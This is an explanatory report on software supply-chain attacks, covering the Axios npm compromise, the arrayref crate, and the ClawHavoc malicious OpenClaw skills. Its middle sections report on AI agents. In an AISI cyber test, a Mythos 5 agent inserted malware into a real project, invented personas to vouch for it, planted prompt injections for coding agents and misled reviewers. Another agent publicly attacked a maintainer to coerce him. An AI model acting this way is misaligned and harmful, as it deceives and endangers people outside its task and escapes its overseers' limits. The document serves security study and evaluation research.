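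As with event-stream, the harmful code was in a new dependency, plain-crypto-js. Tafani-Dereeper found the source code of Axios 1.14.1 identical to that of 1.14.0, and none of it used the dependency. But plain-crypto-js ran a script when it was installed, even though Axios never called it. Developers who installed Axios during those hours without pinning the version also installed the trojan.

Socket's scanner recognised the malicious package 16 minutes before Axios began to install it, but removing the malware from the registry took more than three hours.

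The attackers used Saayman's GitHub account to slow the response. Ashish Kurmi of StepSecurity, another security firm, filed two reports in the project's public issue list, and both disappeared. Saayman later confirmed he had not deleted them. Huntress's analysts were already investigating infected machines by then, but they first shared a public warning among themselves at 02:56 UTC, nearly two hours after users began reporting the problem. The deletions may have added to that delay.

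DigitalBrainJS was the first person from the project to respond, but had lower permissions than the stolen account, so could neither shut the attackers out nor stop them from undoing a repair. DigitalBrainJS instead proposed a change that would mark the bad versions as deprecated, told users about the vanished reports, and asked npm to step in. npm removed the versions and revoked the project's publishing tokens. Saayman himself responded about four hours after the first malicious release.

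It would have helped if DigitalBrainJS could have suspended a colleague's account, but a malicious collaborator like Jia Tan could use that power to lock out an honest maintainer. Appealing to the registry avoids that problem, though it means waiting for somebody there to act.

### Infections

Huntress counted at least 135 computers that contacted the attackers' server during the exposure. It counted only machines it monitors, so the true number was higher. Trend Micro, a larger security company, reported signs of the attack in government, finance, healthcare and several other sectors, and gave no total. Axios is usually downloaded roughly 600,000 times an hour, but that rate is a poor guide to the damage because many projects are locked to an older version and never received the new ones.

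Tafani-Dereeper found bugs in the Windows and Linux versions of the trojan that limited what the attackers could do with some of these machines. The Linux version sent off a list of the user's files and then crashed on automated build machines, which are among the most common places to install npm packages.

One of the build systems that downloaded the bad version belonged to OpenAI. Collina recounts that the company used the system to sign its Mac apps and afterwards replaced the certificates for ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas, so older copies of those apps would stop working in May. OpenAI traced the problem to its own settings, which did not tie a component to one exact version and accepted new packages as soon as they appeared. npm removed both releases within three hours, so a one-day wait would have kept them out.

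### The protections Axios had

Reports conflict on whether Axios used trusted publishing, in which a registered build service releases a package with short-lived credentials instead of a stored token. On the day of the attack, Willison (2026) noted in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* that Axios had only an open proposal to adopt it. A month later, Collina's article also discussed what would have happened "if Axios had used trusted publishing". But StepSecurity reported that legitimate 1.x releases already used it.

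npm's own records settle the matter for the 1.x series. Tafani-Dereeper retrieved them for both versions. For 1.14.0 they name GitHub's build service as the publisher and include the identifier of a trusted-publishing configuration. For 1.14.1 they name Saayman's account, with no such configuration, and give an email address that the attackers had substituted for his. Saayman supplied the rest on GitHub within hours of the attack. He had set up trusted publishing for 1.x, but the older 0.x series still relied on a long-lived token, which he then revoked.

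A limitation of npm may explain the gap. In September, GitHub, which owns npm, announced in *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) that a package could have more than one trusted publishing configuration. Before that, maintainers whose releases didn't all fit one configuration had to find a workaround or keep a long-lived token. The announcement doesn't mention Axios, but a project with two release series fits the description.

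Using trusted publishing for both series would still not have been enough. It gives maintainers a safer way to publish releases, but npm continues to accept releases made by token or by hand. A separate setting requires a second login factor and refuses tokens. Optimism's *Stop Rotating npm Tokens. Delete Them* recommends this setting specifically against attacks like the one on Axios. Axios can't have had it on, because its 0.x releases needed a token.

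Huntress offered a different explanation. It reported that the 1.x build passed npm both a stored token and short-lived credentials, and that npm uses the token when it has both, so trusted publishing had never really been in effect. VentureBeat also described a long-lived token defeating the project's newer protections. The leftover token may well have existed. But according to npm's documentation, npm tries short-lived credentials first and falls back to tokens, and the record for 1.14.0 shows that trusted publishing worked for that release.

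After the attack, Saayman outlined plans to reset all his devices and credentials, make releases immutable (so that nobody can alter them after publication), tighten the build settings and adopt trusted publishing, according to The Hacker News. The plan to adopt trusted publishing probably accounts for some of the confusion, because registry records show that Axios already had this protection for its main series. Saayman can only have meant extending it or making it compulsory.

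### Why two-factor login did not help

In the first hours, Saayman said he had two-factor authentication on "practically everything" and could not understand how anyone had got in. He first guessed that the attackers had used a recovery code. Collina quotes him as saying later that they had enough control to take over from his browser by "lifting sessions or cookies".

When someone logs in with a password and a second factor, the website stores a small file called a cookie in their browser so that they don't have to log in again on every page. Anyone who obtains the cookie can use the session without logging in. Two-factor authentication doesn't prevent this because it protects the login step, which Saayman had already completed.

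It is unclear which credential the attackers used to publish the release. Huntress and StepSecurity both reported a stolen npm token, while the post-mortem mentions only account credentials. The registry record is consistent with either, since it shows that the release came from Saayman's account and did not go through the build service. A long-lived token for automatic releases would also have bypassed two-factor login, because it is designed to work without a person entering a code.

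If npm had accepted Axios releases only from the build service, the attackers would have had to work through the project's public repository, where other people might have seen them. This might have delayed the attackers rather than stopped them, because they also controlled Saayman's GitHub account. Feross Aboukhadijeh, Socket's chief executive, therefore went a little too far when he concluded that neither two-factor login nor trusted publishing makes any difference once a trojan is on a maintainer's machine.

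Collina's main proposal, to have a second maintainer approve every release of the most popular packages, would probably have worked better, because no single account could publish a release alone. At Axios the second person could have been DigitalBrainJS, who used a different computer and spotted the attack quickly. Collina accepts that the rule is hard to apply to a package with one maintainer.

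### Stolen access and granted authority

Jia Tan's position was secure because Collin had agreed to it, and a maintainer in good standing could explain away awkward questions. The Axios attackers were impersonating a real maintainer who might return at any moment, so they couldn't explain anything and deleted the questions instead.

The malicious Axios releases were also discovered far sooner, within about an hour of the first one, compared with about five weeks for the backdoored xz. Yet the Axios compromise did more harm. Nobody is known to have used the xz backdoor, while the Axios trojan was running on a stranger's computer in under two minutes. Millions of build systems fetch Axios automatically, so even a short compromise can do harm.

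The advice that followed xz is of limited use here. Ginn and Arasaratnam had warned maintainers about little-known people who press for more control over a project, but nobody pressed Saayman for control. The decision that exposed Axios was whether to update a meeting program, so a maintainer who carefully reviews every contribution can still lose the project this way.

### The attribution to UNC1069

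On the day of the attack, Google's threat intelligence group attributed it to UNC1069, Google's label for a financially motivated group with links to North Korea that has been active since at least 2018 (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026, *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*).

Their best evidence is the trojan itself, which they identify as an updated version of WAVESHAPER, a program they had already attributed to the group. Both versions check in with their server in the same way, send it the same unusual description of themselves, and save further programs in the same temporary folders. The attackers' server also received a connection from a VPN node (a relay that hides a user's location) that UNC1069 had used before, and neighbouring addresses on the same hosting network had past links to the group. The network evidence is weaker because VPN and hosting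 companies have other customers.

Saayman's account, published two days later, strengthened the case for attributing the attack to UNC1069. He said that Google's published description of the group's methods, including the false company contact and the staged call, matched his experience. Other investigators have documented similar calls by BlueNoroff, another name for North Korean hackers, so the method alone wouldn't identify one group. Together with the malware, it makes the attribution to UNC1069 convincing. The link between UNC1069 and North Korea depends on Google's earlier work, which the Axios evidence doesn't test.

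The choice of victim was fairly new. Taylor Monahan, a security researcher, told The Hacker News that these attackers had historically gone after cryptocurrency founders, investors and public figures, taking over each person's accounts to reach the next. With a maintainer's account, attackers can reach many more people at once, without needing any of them to answer a message.

### arrayref, August 2026

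Rust is a programming language whose packages, called crates, come from a registry named crates.io. On 20 August 2026, somebody used a real maintainer's account to publish malicious versions of three crates. The best known was arrayref, a small utility. McCarthy and Read (2026), in *Rust Supply Chain Attack on arrayref*, report finding it in three quarters of the computing environments where Rust is present. It had not had a dependency in ten years, but the malicious version added one that downloaded a backdoor when a developer built a project.

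*Supply chain attack on arrayref* (Goregaokar, 2026) gives the Rust security team's account. A report about the malicious dependency arrived at 07:15 UTC, the same minute the attackers published the bad version of arrayref. They published their versions of the other two crates about twenty minutes later. The team deleted the bad arrayref version after 86 minutes and the other two after 90 and 107 minutes, and locked the account.

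The attackers also withdrew the earlier versions of the crates. Rust's installer warns developers when a version they rely on has been withdrawn, and anyone who upgraded in response got the malicious one, according to Wiz, the security firm where McCarthy and Read work. Even so, RustSec (2026), an advisory database, records 2,285 downloads of the malicious arrayref, less than a tenth of the crate's downloads in that time, because most projects had an older version written into their lockfiles (lists of the exact versions they use).

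It is unclear whether anyone deceived the maintainer. Goregaokar wrote that the team did not believe the maintainer was acting maliciously, that "their computer or credentials are likely compromised", and that the team was still trying to make contact. A fake video call could explain the compromise, but so could a leaked token. Larsen and colleagues had warned in March that hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets might be in circulation after that month's attacks, and an attacker with a working credential would not need to contact the maintainer.

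The argument that the attackers used a video call depends mostly on who they were. McCarthy and Read found that the arrayref backdoor contacted its server through the same unusual address path as malware from a June attack on Mastra, a set of npm packages. Microsoft attributes the Mastra attack to a North Korean group. One victim also reported traffic to an internet address that Google had listed as suspected UNC1069 infrastructure in its Axios analysis. This overlap makes a North Korean connection plausible, but even a certain attribution would not show how the attackers got into this account, since a group that stages video calls can also use stolen passwords.

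### The Rust warning, September 2026

Four weeks later, the Rust project warned of what it believed was an ongoing campaign against its members and the owners of popular crates. *Be alert* (Harvey, 2026) describes video calls about opportunities such as a job, project or contract. During the call, the attackers try to get the target to run a command or install something, such as a supposedly missing audio codec (a component that processes sound). They set up new companies for the purpose, with believable LinkedIn profiles.

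Saayman's attackers had impersonated an existing company, so a message to the real founder might have exposed them, but that check isn't possible when the company is newly invented. Harvey's most practical advice is for maintainers to try to set up the call themselves, on a platform they already use. They then don't have to judge a stranger's honesty, and they have no reason to install anything from a stranger's meeting page.

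The attempts at deception are well supported here because the project's own security team describes how they work. However, Harvey names no victim, links no malicious release to the calls, and doesn't mention arrayref or North Korea. Kovacs (2026), in *Rust Team Members and Popular Crate Owners Targeted via Video Calls*, considers it unclear whether the calls belong to earlier campaigns against Rust, though the techniques match those of North Korean attackers. The September calls have not been shown to explain what happened in August. So far, only the Axios case has both a maintainer who has described being deceived and a malicious release that resulted from the deception.

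## An AI agent presses a maintainer to accept malware, July 2026

People carried out the deception in the attacks on event-stream, xz Utils and Axios. In July 2026, a language model tried to deceive a maintainer during a test of its hacking skills by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that measures what advanced AI models can do. The model's task was to break into a simulated network. Instead, it spent much of a day and a half trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the test, and it invented people to vouch for the code.

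### The test and the count

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which people or agents can practise attacks. An agent must break into the range and retrieve a protected piece of data without human help. AISI's *Incident Report* records 122 runs by seven models, including 43 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests in the public versions. Both were standard in its cyber testing.

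On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages according to *UK Cyber Test*, Gooding's account of AISI's longer technical report.

In 10 of the runs, the reviewers found 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not 19 separate attacks.

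These numbers are a poor guide to how the models compare. One model took such action in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent), another in one of 35 (3 per cent), and the other five in none of their 44 runs, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub inviting other agents on the same challenge to cooperate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found the messages and used what it had left. One persistent agent or leftover account could therefore add several actions to a model's total. Some of the runs also had a faulty prompt.

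### The most serious run

The run lasted 34.5 hours. The agent searched the public internet for words connected with the range's fictional setting and found myNetwork, a real network-scanning tool on GitHub. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* adds that the developer's email address used a domain that the agent had already seen in the test environment's records. Both matches were coincidences, but the agent concluded that a machine inside the range would automatically download the tool's next release, so whoever controlled that release could get into the simulated network.

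The agent then behaved much as a human attacker would. It looked up the maintainers, collected their email addresses and read their activity on GitHub. Under the name miraholt31, it opened a pull request that fixed a crash but also contained malicious code, and commented that it had reviewed the change and thought it was ready to merge.

A GitHub user soon warned publicly that the pull request contained malware. The agent denied it, then used a second account to support the denial. According to CybersecAsia, the agent posed there as a German engineer named "Lena Brandt". Brandt claimed to use myNetwork and to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) describes a diagram from AISI's technical report that includes a summary of the agent's reasoning at this point. The agent planned to delay the second comment by a few minutes so that it "reads as independent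 feedback rather than coordinated". It then used the first account to thank Brandt for the independent verification.

SecurityBrief UK gives a slightly different order of events, in which the agent invented the reviewer because the maintainer had not accepted the change. Gooding, SC Media and the diagram all place Brandt's appearance after the public warning, which would make her review a defence against that warning rather than an ordinary endorsement.

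The agent also privately sent people five file transfers under made-up names. Two carried malicious code, and the other three urged the maintainer to merge the change and publish a release. AISI could not determine whether anyone opened the transfers.

The agent also wrote messages for other AI agents to read. In a public bug report, it planted instructions for three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, to download and run a script. This was prompt injection, which also played a part in the case of Cline, a coding tool whose users received a malicious release. In another message, written in the style of an automated bot, the agent falsely told the next AI agent that the pull request had been approved and was waiting for somebody to merge it. A maintainer who relied on a coding agent to sort incoming reports might have personally refused the change while the coding agent acted on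 the planted text.

### How a student and the maintainer stopped it

The user who gave the warning was Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas who had no role in the project. CybersecAsia reports that he came across the pull request after more than 20 of his internship applications had been rejected. He also found the bug report with the planted instructions.

Demir told Reuters, in an interview summarised by SC Media, that he didn't realise he was arguing with an AI agent. Because two accounts were contradicting him, he began to doubt his conclusion. He confirmed that the code was malicious by running it in an isolated environment and using Claude to help evaluate it. His test briefly let the agent run commands in that environment, but the agent did not escape or obtain any credentials.

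The agent then changed its story. It edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless, described the malicious code as left over from private testing, and kept asking the maintainer to merge the pull request. The maintainer concluded that the pull request contained malware and closed it.

Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports AISI's finding that earlier versions of the code could have compromised developers or users if merged. The final version depended on an address inside the cyber range and would not have worked anywhere else. AISI found no resulting harm, but it judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

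The contribution had most of what a busy maintainer looks for in a stranger's work. The fix looked legitimate, a self-described user had reviewed it, and the contributor answered criticism and appeared to admit a mistake. One agent produced the fix, the review and the replies. Brandt played much the same role as Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens did in the xz pressure campaign.

Demir's experience shows how well this kind of pressure can work on someone who is right. He had already seen the malicious code, but the discussion made him less sure. He became certain again by running the code, since the invented reviewers could not change what it did.

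Unlike Jia Tan, the agent had no long record of useful work, and it could hardly have built one in a day and a half. A maintainer who accepts code only from people with an established history would have been fairly safe from miraholt31, but would also turn away every newcomer.

### How much the test conditions explain

AISI asks for caution in interpreting a small number of events that occurred under very specific conditions. It tested the models in a configuration that the public cannot buy, and it found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. Willison thought attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" given that the filters were off and internet access was unlimited.

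The faulty prompt is a more serious complication. Agents on the newer, harder range received the prompt for the older one, which ruled the machine they were supposed to enter first out of bounds. An agent that took the prompt literally had no permitted way to solve the challenge. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, and Gooding says the error was present in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs.

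AISI nevertheless concluded that the error does not fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs agents went beyond the test even though they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly. This is a fair conclusion about unsanctioned actions in general, but the evidence is weaker for the attack on myNetwork, since no agent with a correct prompt went as far. The faulty prompt may well have helped turn a tendency to go beyond the test into a day and a half of deception.

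Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to leave outsiders alone. AISI explains that it had not been clear that models with alignment training (training meant to make them act as their developers intend) needed such instructions. The omission matters for preventing a repeat, but it is a weak excuse for the model, since a human tester hired to break into a practice network would hardly need to be told not to invent a German engineer.

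These conditions gave the agent a difficult goal and the means to reach strangers, but they did not require deception. The agent came up with the false identities itself. AISI described this as the first time it had seen unprompted deception this severe against a real person. It has since begun adding network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

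### Whether the agent took the maintainer for a real person

In its written reasoning, the agent called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In August, AISI could not say how far the agent understood that they were real people. On the day of the disclosure, Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" about how to test such agents safely, according to *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) by Axios (the news site, not the JavaScript library).

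AISI and Anthropic each published a longer investigation on 23 October. By then Anthropic judged its model more harshly. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company considered the behaviour severe, and describes it as overreach and dishonesty.

AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested the "personas" explanation by experiment. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their transcript with a summary, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the run at the point where the agent was about to submit the malicious change and edited the agent's summary. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test or that the agent was on the real internet. Then they let the model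 continue, with a simulator answering its commands so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 trials. After the researchers added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in three of 25 trials.

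The evidence about the maintainer changed the model's answers but not its actions, while an explicit ban stopped it all but three times in 25. A ban would therefore probably have helped in July, but it fails too often to rely on. The results are also hard to explain as an honest mistake about who was real, because better information should have corrected that mistake.

Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but Järviniemi and colleagues saw the same gap between words and actions in five of the six other models in this comparison, including GPT-5.6 Sol and two newer Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, and not whether an attack would cause harm, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

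When Mythos 5 explained why it had called the maintainer simulated, 90 per cent of its answers cited a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding agent in the repository, and 83 per cent cited a mention of AI coding tools in the maintainer's profile. Almost half cited an invitation to contribute, and almost as many cited the maintainer's habit of merging changes quickly without outside review. Mythos 5 treated these details as signs that the test's designers had planted a target, but they are normal for a developer who works alone with an AI assistant and would like some help.

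Every invalid argument the researchers catalogued supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and the attack therefore acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. They acknowledge that the evidence for that cause is indirect, since they don't know the details of the training. They also had to rely heavily on the model's written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

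Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about a separate incident that it had disclosed on 30 July. In another cyber test, Mythos 5 was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI, which did not require a maintainer's approval. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. Anthropic at first attributed this to operational failure, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation, but later decided that the model's reasoning was biased towards that belief.

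METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts of the myNetwork attack for a separate review.

### A hundred simulated maintainers

AISI also built a test to measure how common such attacks are, described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). An automated process writes varied scenarios in which a model is given a cyber challenge with a stated target, in an entirely simulated environment. The model starts with a summary of earlier failed attempts, as agents sometimes did in the July runs. The researchers record whether it targets anyone else, such as an open-source maintainer.

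Järviniemi and colleagues report results for eight models across 100 scenarios. The last column gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
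| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

This is a much better comparison than the July count because every model faced the same scenarios and no agent could pick up another's accounts. It confirms that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to the behaviour and suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions in July were not a fluke.

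The table counts only attempted delivery, the last stage of an attack, so it leaves out a good deal of earlier deception. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27 per cent of its runs, more than three times as often as it attempted delivery. That figure may be too low, because most of its runs ended early when it ran out of room for more text.

When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, the main reason in their written reasoning was usually a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. GPT-5.5's score of zero therefore partly reflects how hard the attack was. The newer Anthropic models more often reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is more encouraging. But they also raised the possibility that someone was testing their alignment much more often; Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of its runs. The researchers could not tell how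 much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising a test.

GPT-6 Astra has the opposite problem. In 89 per cent of its runs it correctly stated that its command results were fabricated, so it might act differently if it thought the people were real. The July case is a reason not to excuse it on those grounds, because Mythos 5 had also called its target simulated and was wrong.

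### Agents that approach maintainers outside tests

Maintainers were dealing with autonomous agents before AISI's test. On 1 February 2026, an agent named Kai Gritun opened a GitHub account. Within two weeks it had submitted 103 pull requests to 95 projects, according to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*. Maintainers accepted several, including at the widely used JavaScript projects Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, without knowing that the contributor was an AI system. The agent discussed its changes with reviewers and improved them. It later emailed maintainers to look for business.

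TechNadu describes the code as good enough to pass human review, and nothing in its account suggests malware. The maintainers understood what the code did but were mistaken about who had written it. A long list of accepted contributions has been one of the better reasons to trust a stranger, because it used to take a person months to build. It is weaker evidence of commitment when an agent can start one in two weeks.

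Another agent turned hostile after a refusal, this time outside any test. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, rejected a pull request from an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets people run their own agents. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure him to reverse the decision. Anthropic cites the case as a real-world warning sign in its research on misaligned agents. The agent hid no malware and attacked in public, so this was coercion rather than the kind of deception AISI saw.

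## ClawHub: a skill marketplace open to any publisher, 2026

The agent that published a personal attack on a matplotlib maintainer ran on OpenClaw. At about the same time, a large malware campaign targeted OpenClaw's users. The attackers opened accounts on ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills, and uploaded more than a thousand malicious skills in under two weeks without having to approach any maintainers.

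### What an OpenClaw skill could reach

Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent first called Clawdbot and then, briefly, Moltbot. It runs on the user's own computer, where it can execute commands, change files and contact other services. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, it also acts without being asked, based on what it predicts the user wants. By the time of that article, more than 100,000 people had starred the project on GitHub.

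An agent like this is most useful when it can access much of its owner's data and many of their accounts. *ClawdPwned*, a paper on malicious OpenClaw skills, mentions users who connected the agent to Slack workspaces, financial accounts and social media. Others gave it access to their email, WhatsApp messages and calendars.

An installed OpenClaw skill shares this access. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), by Google's malware-scanning service VirusTotal, warns that a bad skill can affect essentially the whole system unless the user isolates the agent. OpenClaw itself says a malicious skill could, among other things, send messages in the user's name.

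### What a publisher needed in January

Publishing a skill on ClawHub required little more than a GitHub account, and nobody reviewed skills before they appeared. An early version of OpenClaw's *docs* describes the marketplace as "open by default" and requires the account to be at least a week old, to slow down abuse without keeping out legitimate contributors.

The one-week rule may not have applied for all of January, because the early page that describes it also describes a system for reporting bad skills. *ClawHavoc*, by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, says that Steinberger added reporting only after the attack became public. Antiy's report of 5 February named the one-week rule as the only restriction on publishers. The rule would have made little difference, since an attacker could wait a week or use an older account.

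ClawHub opened in January with fewer than 2,000 skills and had nearly 50,000 by April, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026).

### ClawHavoc

Antiy dates the first malicious skill, a supposed trading bot, to 27 January. A few more followed over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts began releasing 386 malicious skills.

The security firm Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) is written in the voice of Alex, an OpenClaw agent that the researcher Oren Yomtov used in his work. Yomtov and the agent audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and Yomtov checked the findings himself. They found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which used nearly identical methods and appeared to belong to one campaign.

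Four days later, Antiy reported 1,184 malicious packages from twelve accounts. Koi's later update, on 16 February, raised its own count to only 824. Koi scanned the skills on the marketplace, while Antiy searched ClawHub's historical repository, which also held skills that the site had already removed. Antiy may also have counted several versions of the same skill separately.

Most of the 1,184 malicious skills Antiy counted were no longer on ClawHub when it published its report, so they did not make up a third of the 3,498 skills then listed. Some removed files were still accessible, though. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* complained in February that the project's GitHub repository was still serving malicious skills after several warnings.

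The figures for the largest account, hightower6eu, also seem to disagree until one looks at what each covers:

| Malicious skills from hightower6eu | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 314 | Skills VirusTotal had analysed by 2 February, with the number still rising |
| 354 | The account's share of the mass release that began on 31 January, according to Antiy |
| 677 | Everything Antiy found from the account in the upload history, up to 5 February |

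The best figure for the account's uploads is 677, and the other two are partial counts. Antiy's count of 354 for this one account is higher than the 341 malicious skills Koi found across all accounts. Koi may have compiled its list before the uploads finished or after ClawHub had removed some skills, or it may have missed a few.

Two of the campaign's twelve accounts published 1,067 of the 1,184 packages, or 90 per cent, and five others published only two each. Antiy had not worked out how the account holders were related.

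### Whom the attackers deceived

Most of the malicious skills depended on the user following instructions. A skill's documentation looked professional and was often 500 to 700 lines long, and Antiy thinks an AI model probably wrote it. It included instructions, under a heading such as "Prerequisites", to first install a helper program, which was the malware. On Macs, the malware was usually Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that developers use to log in to servers.

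Jason Saayman of Axios had fallen for much the same request in a fake Teams meeting that attackers staged for him alone. The ClawHavoc attackers instead copied their request into hundreds of skills.

The request was also believable on ClawHub because people who run their own agents are used to installing extra components. Antiy notes that many of them are programmers who would be suspicious of an unexpected email attachment but are less wary of what look like developer tools. Less technical users might not have managed to follow the instructions.

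The attackers picked names that people were likely to search for or type by mistake. Koi found 29 variations on ClawHub's name, over a hundred supposed cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, and skills presented as updaters for other software. Many of the skills had names that differed only in a random ending.

A few skills were harmful without a false prerequisite. Koi describes two that worked as search tools for a betting market but opened a backdoor during normal use. Another, presented as a weather tool, sent the attacker a file where OpenClaw users kept the keys to their paid AI services.

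It is less clear how often the attackers deceived agents. VirusTotal and Koi describe instructions meant for the user, such as downloading a file or pasting text into a terminal. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, describes similar instructions as directing the agent to run the malware. Both could be right, because an agent reads the same file and can follow the instructions in it. An agent might also pass the instructions on to its user, who would then hear them from an assistant they trust. The published accounts don't record how many infections happened each way.

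Attackers could also mislead people by manipulating rankings. In January, before ClawHavoc, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly put a test skill with a simulated backdoor on the marketplace and raised its download count to more than 4,000. The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot* quotes him explaining that the site did not check for repeat downloads by the same person. Downloads also helped determine a skill's ranking, so the false count made the skill easier to find and made it seem safer.

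O'Reilly's test makes it hard to estimate the number of victims from downloads. Antiy found that 60 malicious skills from one account were still available on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads between them. Some of those downloads may have been automatic or faked, and some users will have installed a skill without following its instructions. Tencent reports 247,000 confirmed installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency for the whole campaign. Neither figure appears in Antiy's report, although Tencent uses the same totals of 1,184 skills and twelve accounts.

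### Did attackers need a maintainer?

Tencent also calls the twelve accounts "compromised". If attackers had stolen them from established publishers, ClawHavoc would have resembled the Axios attack. Antiy instead describes attackers who registered as ClawHub developers themselves, which fits the evidence better. An account that uploads several hundred near-identical skills within days, all of them malicious, looks like it was opened for that purpose. A few of the smaller accounts might still have belonged to real publishers, but they contributed very little to the campaign.

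Each attacker on ClawHub in early 2026 was the maintainer of their own malicious skill, with full authority to release it. Going by the number of malicious skills, compromising other maintainers was not the main way into this marketplace. Its operators and users could have stopped the attackers, but the operators did not review uploads, and users had little basis for judging the skills.

This is partly because the marketplace was new. In January, few skills could have had enough users to be worth taking over, and publishing hundreds of new ones took far less work than winning a single maintainer's trust. As some skills become popular, their publishers will become more attractive targets.

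The number of malicious skills is also a poor measure of harm, since most of the 1,184 may have had few or no users. The data on victims is too weak to determine whether new skills or hijacked projects have done more damage to agent users.

A malicious skill can also give an attacker access to a software package. Many OpenClaw users are software developers, and Atomic Stealer takes browser sessions and login keys. A developer who installed a fake YouTube tool could therefore have lost the credentials for a package that thousands of other people use, even if the thief had not planned to target it. None of the reports on ClawHavoc traces a later package attack to it.

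### VirusTotal, ClawScan and the skills they missed

By 3 February OpenClaw's volunteers had removed the known malicious skills by hand, though they missed some. Users could now report skills, and the marketplace automatically hid any skill after about three people reported it. Reporting works only after somebody notices a problem, and publishers can add 386 skills in a day.

Later in February OpenClaw began sending every published skill to VirusTotal. The service first checked whether it already had a record of the exact set of files. If it didn't, a language model read the skill's instructions and scripts and summarised what they would do. ClawHub approved skills that the model classified as benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned all active skills daily, in case a harmless one had changed.

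Using a language model was sensible because VirusTotal's conventional antivirus engines had all missed one of hightower6eu's skills, a supposed Yahoo Finance tool. The skill contained almost no code, because the harm came from what people downloaded by following its instructions. OpenClaw acknowledged that a carefully written prompt injection would not show up in a database of known threats.

ClawHub also introduced its own reviewer, ClawScan, which looks for mismatches between a skill's stated purpose and the access it requests. ClawHub notes on its audit pages that ClawScan reads the files without running them.

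Unit 42 then examined the marketplace between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that users could still download:

- Two claimed to help people use TradingView, a service for following financial markets. They told users to complete a setup step that installed a password-stealing program on Macs. An account published them on 17 May with the same kind of false prerequisite as ClawHavoc.
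- A third, omnicogg, offered to connect an agent to services such as Reddit and Spotify. It delivered Atomic Stealer, and its publisher had packaged it so that many scanners would not process it fully.
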